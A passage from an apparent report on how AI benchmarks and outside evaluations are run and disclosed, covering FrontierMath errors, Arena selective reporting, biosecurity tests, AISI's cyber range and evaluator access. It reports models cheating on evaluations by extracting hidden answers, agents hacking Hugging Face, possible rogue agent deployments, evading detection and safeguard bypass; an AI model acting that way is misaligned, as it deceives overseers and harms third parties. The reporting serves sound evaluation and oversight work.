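where $a$ is its accuracy on the sound problems. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems were faulty, so a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* had reported 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro. That looks like a model that fails almost half the time, but it corresponds to about 91% on the sound problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives the model's score on the corrected version as 87.7%, reasonably close to that figure.

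The change in Tier 4 was even larger. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's score rose from about 35% to 72.5%. That is an increase from 17 problems to about 29, and Epoch AI had corrected 12. The figures come from different sources and may involve different settings, but they suggest that the model had been solving nearly all the corrected problems without getting credit.

Epoch AI's newsletter reports that all the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed similar. This makes sense because the faulty problems had cost every model points. Someone using the earlier FrontierMath scores to pick the best model would have made much the same choice, but would have badly underestimated how close AI was to research-level mathematics.

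The errors also distorted forecasts. When models had collectively solved 57% of the problems, Epoch AI estimated that about 20% were probably out of reach. The audit later found 58% of the problems to be sound. Models may therefore have already solved most of the problems they could get credit for, and part of the apparent limit on AI came from errors in the answer key.

### Would publication have exposed the errors sooner?

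Publication would have given many more people a chance to find the errors. Developers whose models lost points would have had a reason to look, and mathematicians could have checked problems in their own fields. SWE-bench Verified shows that a public test can get a thorough outside audit, although that audit took 18 months to appear.

Epoch AI had published 12 FrontierMath problems as examples, and one of them contained a mistake in the question. The published set dates from February 2025 and Epoch AI corrected the mistake in January 2026, so it apparently lasted almost 11 months even though anyone could have noticed it. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written, a 12-digit number, and getting no credit for it.

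OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions from an early stage, and its models were losing points to the errors, but the faulty problems stayed in the benchmark until 2026. Checking the problems takes hours or days of expert work, which few people will do unpaid. Publishing the problems would probably have exposed some of the errors sooner, but I doubt it would have exposed most of them before AI models were good enough to help find them.

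Epoch AI could also have found many of these errors without publishing anything. When models from different companies independently reach the same 12-digit number and the answer key has a different one, the key or the question is probably wrong. Epoch AI had the models' answers to its private problems and could have searched them for such cases. Models sometimes share a mistake, so a mathematician would have to check each case, but that is much less work than checking all 350 problems.

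### Chatbot Arena and selective reporting

Chatbot Arena gets new questions from its users. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the user votes for the better response before learning which models they were. The leaderboard turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

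Models can't memorise the Arena's prompts in advance because users write new ones, but developers can influence which scores the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

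Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good. Each version's measured score is its true score plus some random error from the votes. If the standard error is $\sigma$ and the errors are independent, the highest of 27 scores exceeds the true level by an average of

$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 27\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{26}\,dx \approx 2.0\,\sigma,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is again the share of it below $x$. A rough check is that all 27 errors fall below $1.95\sigma$ with probability $0.974^{27}$, which is about a half. Most of the advantage comes from the first few versions, since two are already worth $0.56\sigma$ and ten are worth $1.54\sigma$.

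SEAL's early Spanish leaderboard used similar scores, with 95% confidence intervals of about 26 points either way. That implies a standard error of about 13 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 26 points by chance, more than twice the 12-point gap between the top two models.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect for the Arena and found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Luck alone would produce a gain that large only if the standard error were about 65 points, far more than a busy leaderboard should have, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between the versions. They also entered their own variants in the real Arena and found that submitting several could improve a developer's ranking even when the models were identical or nearly so.

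Choosing a version that voters really prefer is ordinary product development and doesn't make the resulting score false, but it is unfair if only some companies can do it. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that it invites every developer to submit more models, and that one company choosing to run more tests doesn't mean another is treated unfairly. That is a reasonable answer about access if smaller developers really get the same terms. But readers still see only one score and don't know how many others the company discarded.

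LMArena could remove the part of the gain that comes from luck by scoring the chosen version only on votes cast after it was chosen. It could also publish how many versions each company tested, so readers could correct the scores themselves. NIST avoids the problem by not letting developers withdraw once it has their software.

Truong and colleagues point to another advantage for large companies. The Arena shows these companies' models to users more often than open-weight models and keeps them on the site longer. More votes make a model's score more precise, and its developer can learn from the extra conversations what Arena users ask and like.

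Scale launched SEAL Showdown, a competitor to LMArena, in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that Showdown collects votes from people in more than 100 countries and ranks models separately by region, profession and age group. The voters are unpaid but get free access to expensive models. A broader group of voters may make the ranking more representative, but it doesn't prevent selective reporting.

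### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues base their proposal to keep test content private and make test design public on the SAT, an American college admission test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications, the reasoning behind them and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues compare four AI tests by the same standard.

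| Test | Privacy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | Medium to high | Moderate | High |
| SEAL | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |
| HELM | Low | High | High |

These ratings are the paper's own judgements, and none of the four tests fully meets its standard. The paper is also inconsistent, because it defines scoring rules as content, which it says should be private, but its conclusion lists scoring methods among the things to disclose. This matters for Chatbot Arena, where Truong and his co-authors worry that developers will optimise for a formula they know. Hiding the formula would also make it harder for outsiders to work out how much developers gain from private testing.

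Supporters of full openness object that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favours people with special access. FrontierMath's first months support the point about access, since the public thought the test was secret while one developer had most of it. To deal with contamination, supporters of openness would keep adding new questions, but new research-level problems are expensive, and a developer could train on each batch as soon as it appeared.

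Supporters of full secrecy care more about uncontaminated scores than about letting others reproduce them. Secrecy doesn't rule out contamination, though the description of a 2026 event at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, claims that contamination is impossible if a model has never seen the benchmark. A closed model's developer receives the questions at the first test, and a secret question can have a public answer. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that provided a shortcut. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

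Public design would have helped with FrontierMath's first problem without revealing any questions. If Epoch AI had been required to publish who paid for the test, who owned it and who could see the answers, contributors could have used that information to decide whether to take part, and readers could have treated the o3 score with more caution.

It would have helped less with the errors in the answer key. Epoch AI already published its instructions to the models, its scoring method and a few sample problems. A reader could have agreed with all of these without learning that the answer to an unpublished problem was missing a minus sign.

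A public design could include evidence about whether the answer key is correct, though. For example, Epoch AI could have asked mathematicians to solve ten randomly chosen problems without seeing the official answers. Because 42% of the problems were faulty, the sample would have had about a 96% chance of containing at least two faulty ones. The result would almost certainly have cast doubt on the earlier estimates, and Epoch AI could have published it without releasing the problems.

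Mathematicians checking the benchmark would have to solve the problems themselves. Reading someone else's solution is a much weaker check, because a reviewer who follows the author's argument can easily repeat the author's mistake, such as a missed sign. Digital Applied reports that earlier human reviews had found errors in only about one problem in 20. Ten independent solutions might take a few weeks of expert time, a small part of what the benchmark cost.

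Epoch AI has since built tests that don't need a secret answer key. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which AI systems have to prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The questions are public and were all unsolved when the benchmark began.

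If a problem is mistranslated into Lean, a correct proof could still answer the wrong question, but outsiders can look for such mistakes. The larger limitation is that each problem loses much of its value as a test once someone publishes a solution. For a separate collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions, according to its *FrontierMath* page. The fees help pay for new problems, and Epoch AI has committed to offering access to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive deals.

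## Tests withheld because their content is dangerous, 2023 to 2026

A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could itself help someone make one if it leaked. Evaluators who test models on biology, chemistry and hacking therefore have to protect the public as well as the validity of their results. If FrontierMath's problems leaked, by contrast, Epoch AI would lose an expensive test, but nobody would be in danger.

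Some of the usual protections for tests don't help when the content is dangerous. A canary string, for example, doesn't stop a person from reading the file. Dangerous answers also remain unsafe to publish after a test is retired, unlike a mathematics problem, which Epoch AI could safely publish once it had stopped using it.

### What a dangerous test can give away

The questions alone can help an attacker. A question about why a procedure failed shows where people tend to get stuck, and a large set sorted by topic is close to a syllabus. The answer key is more dangerous because experts have checked it, so an attacker doesn't have to work out which answers are correct, as they would after searching the web or asking a chatbot.

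An evaluator can review the questions and answers before a test, but nobody knows what the model will produce until the test is run. In a hacking test, a successful output may be a working attack on software that companies use.

Even a test's scores alone can help an attacker choose which model to ask. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) call this "model shopping" in *BioTIER*. Their test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, includes 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users. Of the 52 models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most often, at 96.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 least often, at 5.6%. An attacker would gain little from using several models, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the prompts and adding five more models raised the total only to 388.

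Marshall and colleagues named the models but withheld one topic on which most models answered every prompt. Even the four most cautious models answered up to 83% of the prompts on it. This choice seems sensible. An attacker can find a permissive model by trying a few, and naming the models puts pressure on developers. The topic is harder to discover, and knowing it would also help an attacker against the best-protected models. The scores also reveal less than they may seem to, because the team recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was right.

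### Stand-in questions and restricted questions

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected that developers' tests of dangerous knowledge were mostly private and covered only a few ways of causing harm. Outside researchers couldn't use them to develop safeguards. The team spent more than $200,000 on a public alternative, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking.

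The questions are stand-ins for more dangerous ones. Some test knowledge an attacker would need first, some come from the less sensitive part of a dangerous topic, and some cover one component of a weapon, such as the mechanism that triggers a piece of malicious software.

The team immediately removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question. Lawyers reviewed the benchmark against US export controls, which restrict the sharing of some technical information with foreigners.

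The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions secret to check whether the published questions were good stand-ins for them. If they were, a model should score about as well on both sets, and making it forget the knowledge tested by one set should also remove the knowledge tested by the other. Li and colleagues tried this with two open models, using a training method meant to erase dangerous knowledge. Accuracy on the published biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% for one model and from 76.3% to 30.9% for the other, where guessing would give 25%. Each model's accuracy on the secret questions was similar to its accuracy on the published ones, both before and after the training.

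This is good but limited evidence that the biology stand-ins measure something relevant. With 122 questions, a score can be off by about eight points either way. The team tested only two fairly small models and didn't run the check for chemistry or hacking. Outsiders can't repeat the check without the secret questions.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on the WMDP benchmark probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a plan.

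The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) comes closer to measuring practical help. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it to test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments with viruses, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The developers still restrict access to the questions because advice on fixing a failed experiment is useful to attackers as well as vaccine researchers.

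Developers can get the questions and run the test themselves, but the public has to rely on their accounts of it. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports results on 350 "fully held-out" virology questions from SecureBio. OpenAI let models search the web but blocked certain sites, used software to flag cheating and had people review the flagged runs. The Beam report lists 279 questions in the full test and uses only the 107 that don't require images. The two reports' scores therefore come from different sets of questions, and readers can't see the questions to judge how much the difference matters.

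Several biology tests from 2026 publish some material and restrict the rest. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) introduces SPIKE-Bench, whose owners review each request for the prompts. *BioDisclose* (2026) describes a plan to publish prompts with the sensitive names, quantities and steps replaced by placeholders. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two paired examples from a set of 107 evaluations.

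| Test | What anyone can see | What the owners restrict |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | All the stand-in questions and answers | 122 sensitive biology questions |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Descriptions and scores | Questions and answers |
| BioTIER | Each model's scores and some sample prompts | The full set of prompts and the topic most models fail on |
| SPIKE-Bench | The evaluation framework | Prompts |
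| BioDisclose | Scenario summaries, redacted templates, scoring guide, code and overall results | Unredacted prompts and responses |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Two paired examples | The full set |

Developers who receive a restricted test could still train on it, so Marshall and colleagues have kept a held-out set.

### AISI's hardest simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. It used to adapt public hacking competitions. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these competitions were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented real defenders' monitoring.

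On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI planted no way in. The models had to take control of the company's research systems without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

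Readers can check whether AISI's conclusions follow from its numbers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that its success rate under these conditions is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. If there was also one unfinished run, counting it as a failure would lower the success rate to 92%, so leaving out unfinished runs matters little unless there were many.

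The published figures also help readers correct exaggerated coverage. The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) refers to a run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also gives the medians for successful runs, 15.4 hours and $168.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the many reasons for caution that AISI listed. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to an attack, and some of Windows' built-in defences were off. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

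Readers can't inspect the network or the full records of the runs. The models devised new techniques and built their own tools, so a complete record of a successful run would also serve as instructions for an attack. Removing the dangerous parts would take a lot of work because the records are so long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which implies roughly 900 million for all 12 runs.

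AISI also disclosed a mistake in its setup. The models were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing computers first, then work inwards. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without that first step.

Given the disclosure, readers can lower their estimate of what the models achieved, but they can't work out by how much. Only someone with the network could correct the router and run the test again. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less affected, because if the older model faced the same router, it had the same shortcut and still failed. The newer models also had to defeat the protected systems after reaching them.

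The missing details matter when comparing AISI's results with another evaluator's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in hacking ability but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". These results may differ from AISI's because Irregular's targets were harder, because AISI gave the model more time or a better scaffold, or because of the router. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the two evaluators ran different tests.

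AISI thinks its result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold by carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something close to that, on one simulated network with a shortcut, so the result reasonably supports the rating. It would be much weaker evidence for the other route to the threshold, which requires working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many real critical systems.

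### How much evaluators should tell

According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network of government institutes that test AI agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. But they list what information to share as an open question, because describing a method fully can help others reproduce a dangerous ability.

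The Canadian guide from ISED has the most detailed recommendations. It recommends as much transparency as possible by default, except for datasets with dangerous content, methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and questions that could end up in training data. An evaluator who withholds a dataset should still explain how experts created and validated it, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps write harmless examples. ISED also recommends different levels of detail for different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result, vetted bodies such as other government institutes may get sensitive material, and the developer gets what it needs to fix the problem.

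AISI's account of Zero Energy fits this advice well. It describes the purpose, the conditions, who helped build the network and what went wrong. The guide is less helpful about the score. Under it, evaluators should name the model and its settings, and the exceptions don't cover results that attackers could use to choose a model. Evaluators have to judge such cases themselves, as Marshall and colleagues did.

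One reason to publish more detail is that tests are often wrong. Epoch AI found faults in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and there is no reason to assume experts make fewer mistakes when writing about viruses. An error in a test with dangerous content can do more harm, because a wrong answer key makes a model look safer than it is. Other faults, such as a misconfigured router, can exaggerate the danger and lead a government to restrict a model without good reason.

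Publishing more detail would also help defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reconsider their risks in response to the Zero Energy results. A company that took this advice would want to know which defences had failed.

The argument for withholding dangerous test material is that evaluators can release it later but can't take it back once it is published, and the harms of publishing can be far larger than the benefits. Even if a thousand researchers use a dangerous answer responsibly, one attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. Details that are harmless individually can also be useful to an attacker when combined.

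I find the case for withholding test content much stronger in biology than in hacking. Software companies can often fix a flaw once they know about it, and after most users have installed the fix, the details help defenders more than attackers. Knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus has no comparable fix. In both fields, though, the argument for secrecy applies mainly to the questions, answers and outputs. It doesn't justify hiding the number of failed runs or a mistake in the setup.

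### Options between publishing and withholding

Sharing with vetted groups is already common. BioTIER's owners offer their data to organisations with a record in AI safety research, and SPIKE-Bench's owners vet applicants one by one. Sharing lets more people look for errors, but any recipient could leak the test. If each of 20 groups independently had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18%. Institutes could limit this risk by sharing only with each other, as ISED suggests, or by letting visitors inspect a test without taking a copy.

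Evaluators have also published their methods and the uncertainty in their results while withholding the dangerous items, as AISI did for Zero Energy. Outsiders still can't find errors in a secret answer key, but evaluators could have independent experts check a random sample of the answers, as Epoch AI could have done with FrontierMath.

Delayed release seems largely untried for dangerous test items, but AISI has released information in stages about an incident in its own hacking tests. In August 2026, it published an account and a technical report covering 122 runs by seven models, and promised more as its investigation continued. It published a follow-up in October. An evaluator could also release attack methods in stages, giving them first to the companies whose software is vulnerable and publishing them once fixes are widely installed.

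A delay also gives developers time to strengthen safeguards before anyone publishes a bad score. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. But GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, so a delay doesn't guarantee an improvement. A delay helps even less with an open-weight model, because anyone who has already downloaded it can keep the old version.

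Having a second evaluator repeat the Zero Energy test under the same secrecy is probably the most useful option that nobody appears to have tried. Irregular's work shows that two evaluators can examine the same model, but only a repeat on the same network, with the router corrected, could show how much the mistake mattered. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, but each could catch the other's mistakes or exaggerations.

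Another 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost a second evaluator only about $2,000 in computing at the median price. The evaluator would also need AISI's permission to use the network and a version of the model with its safeguards off, which only OpenAI can provide.

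## Outside testing of closed models through controlled access, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders can test a closed model before its release, or with its safeguards off, only if the developer lets them. Developers usually provide structured access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator gets a connection with more permissions than a customer's. The evaluator's questions still reach those servers, so the arrangement mainly protects the model rather than the questions.

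### What a developer can offer

The simplest form of controlled access is a special API account. The developer connects the account to the unreleased model, raises the usual request limit because it can be too low for a reliable sample, and closes the account on an agreed date.

The developer can also offer versions and settings that customers don't get. A "helpful-only" version, which has no safety training, shows whether a model that refuses a question about viruses could answer it. Some evaluators can turn off the separate filters that screen prompts and replies. Some can read the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, which helps them tell a model that can't do a task from one that refused or held back. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only text.

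Their taxonomy separates what a developer can give into access to the model, information about it and time, and combines these into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an evaluator can do | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, the developer's statements about its own tests | Find obvious dangers and weak safeguards | Harmful outputs and ways round the safeguards |
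| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, next-word probabilities, filter scores | Tool configurations, detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | Measure abilities more precisely and bring out hidden ones | Details of the architecture, weaknesses in the filters |
| AL3 | Viewing and changing the model's internal values, training towards any objective | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and records | Look inside the model for abilities or deception that questioning misses | Training methods and possibly parts of the weights |

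The first two levels come with at least 20 business days of testing, and the third with more.

Information from the developer can change how an evaluator interprets a result. For example, if the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) forbids discussion of pathogens, a low score on a virology test is weak evidence of what the model knows. A developer may share as little as a yes-or-no statement. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI confirmed to METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

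More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator with only a week can get a precise score sooner by reading the model's next-word probabilities. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that any amount of documentation would let a black-box tester reliably find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Long internal reports also help little if the evaluator has no time to read them.

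They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, though they admit the code is open to interpretation. They also argue that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies. Developers had already offered most of its parts, including further training and next-word probabilities, but in separate cases over several years. These cases show that each part is feasible, but not that any company would give one evaluator all of them for a month before a release.

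### What evaluators have received

In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue their own goals, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues did not know of any developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days for testing, or any outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Government institutes have had deeper access to safeguards than to models. OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, test several versions of their filters and gave the institutes filter scores, design details and lists of known weaknesses. This was a sensible place to start, because finding a hole in a filter helps the developer directly and teaches the institute little about how to build the model.

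METR's 2026 reports describe its access in more detail. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about its internal practices.

Even with this access, METR couldn't get a reliable measurement. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

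| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An evaluator who looked only at whether the model passed would have reported the last figure. METR trusted none of the figures and concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That evidence was the long-term trend in AI abilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so the outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own results.

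METR also thought the model's frequent and obvious misbehaviour was reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. A later model that seemed to misbehave less might be better behaved or just better at avoiding detection. METR argues that testing a model before release can't distinguish these cases, and that evaluators would need to examine the developer's internal systems.

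METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR the models' raw reasoning, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they also shared non-public facts, such as how their staff used the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Tests of a finished model alone could not have supported that conclusion, because it also depends on what the agents are allowed to do and who monitors them.

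On-site work is rarer. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period studied as 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not cover the aftermath, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

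An evaluator can also review a developer's argument without access to its model. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on risks from automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use had too small a sample. Readers still have to take some of the evidence on trust, because the case relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published.

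Giving evaluators more access doesn't always give the public more. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Recent access before release has also not always met the 20-day standard. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks and had API access for 10 business days, at least twice as long as AISI and Apollo had a year earlier.

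### Whether outputs are enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no number of questions can show how a model will behave on every input. Testers who can only query a model have to guess which inputs matter, so they miss strange ones that cause failures. They can't study the model separately from its filters, or tell whether a developer has corrected the model's test answers without fixing the underlying fault. The model's explanation of an answer may also not reflect how it reached that answer.

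Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, rejected these objections one by one in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). Her company uses all the historical data it can get to see how a system treated real people, rather than guessing at inputs. O'Neil thinks auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and engineers should find the cause. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find faults, or to find only those that are easy to repair. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, O'Neil doesn't care how it reasons.

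The two sides are mostly answering different questions. O'Neil asks whether a system in use has harmed a group of people. If a bank has made 100,000 loan decisions, split equally between two groups with approval rates near 50%, an auditor could use the records to estimate the difference in approval rates to within about 0.6 percentage points, and looking inside the software would add little.

Casper and colleagues also want to know what a system might do in conditions nobody has observed. An unreleased model has no historical record. If an evaluator sends it 100,000 prompts and gets no dangerous reply, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 prompts of the same kind would produce one. But someone trying to build a weapon will look for the unusual prompt that works, and the calculation gives no limit on that person's chance of success.

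O'Neil's argument is convincing for lending, hiring and similar decisions, where the harm shows up in the records. It is much weaker for dangerous abilities, because the records would show the harm only after it had happened. But O'Neil's point about causes applies to both. A government that only has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release doesn't need to know which part of the network stores the dangerous knowledge. It needs deeper access only if questioning the model might miss that knowledge.

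### What deeper access adds

Next-word probabilities make test results more precise. Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions, and the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across them. With one attempt per question, the score can be off by about 10 percentage points either way. If the evaluator instead reads the probability the model gives each correct answer, the error falls to less than 6 points, as if the test had 300 questions. Probabilities help even more with rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular short reply once in 1,000 attempts, a black-box tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it, while a grey-box tester can read the reply's probability in one attempt.

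The gain is smaller for models that reason at length before answering. The probability of their final answer depends on the preceding reasoning, which varies between attempts, so the evaluator still has to repeat the question.

Further training can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety training. Li and colleagues developed a training method that cut two models' scores on dangerous biology questions almost to the level of guessing. A black-box tester can't tell whether such a method removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. An evaluator who can train the model further can give it a little training on harmless related material, and if that restores the score, the knowledge was still there.

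Examining a model's internals can also uncover what questioning it missed. The 2025 experiments that Charnock and colleagues cite for this used open models, whose internals anyone can examine. The experiments are good evidence that deeper access can reveal more, but they don't show how often it would change the conclusions about a leading closed model. A developer could test this fairly simply by giving one team black-box access and another white-box access to the same model, then comparing the conclusions each team reached before seeing the other's.

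### What could go wrong

Developers worry about theft and leaks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to sort these worries by type of access. Their taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, held three online workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google supported the project.

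They describe seven risks:

- Model theft: someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's outputs.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by adding a backdoor.
- Safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards.
- Accidental exposure: a mistake makes sensitive material available.
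- Credential compromise: someone steals an evaluator's passwords or keys.
- Access persistence: a connection stays open after the evaluation ends.

The paper adds weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. A matrix rates each combination of access and risk as low, medium or high. The summary mentions six types of access, but the matrix has eight.

| Type of access | Risks rated high |
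|---|---|
| Querying the model | Safety bypass |
| Reading its internals | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing its internals | Model manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Access persistence |
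| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without this kind of access. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, so a developer can't use them alone to decide whether a test is worth the risk. They also don't show how much risk an evaluator adds beyond what customers already pose. Querying is rated high for safety bypass, but anyone with an account can query a public model and try to bypass its safeguards. An evaluator with the same access adds almost nothing to that risk, but one with a helpful-only version increases it.

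Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some of their conclusions fit the matrix poorly. For example, they name querying and evaluation data as the least risky types overall, although configuration is the only type without a high rating. They also call for common terms, but they borrow the levels of Charnock and colleagues and move some of the contents between them. Raw reasoning and system prompts belong to AL1 in the original and to AL2 in the RUSI version, so a developer and an evaluator could both agree to "AL1" and expect different things.

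### What has gone wrong

Hurel and colleagues give a real example for each of the seven risks and for weaponisation. Most of the examples have nothing to do with evaluators. They include an alleged theft of trade secrets by a Google employee, a criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware, and OpenAI's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained on its models' outputs. Only one of the eight involves outside researchers with approved access to a model. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is strong evidence against handing out weights widely, but it has little bearing on API access, which doesn't give evaluators a file to share.

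The evaluator METR (2026) has since described two incidents at its own organization. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server that anyone could reach over the internet. The server was meant to require a login, but a bug in the AI-written software silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server and got an agent's API key by asking the agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

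METR didn't notice the theft at first because its own evaluations also use enormous amounts of text and often produce error messages. It wasn't paying for the usage, so it received no bill that could have alerted it, and the developer couldn't set a spending limit on such keys. The stolen key worked only with public models, so the attacker gained no special access.

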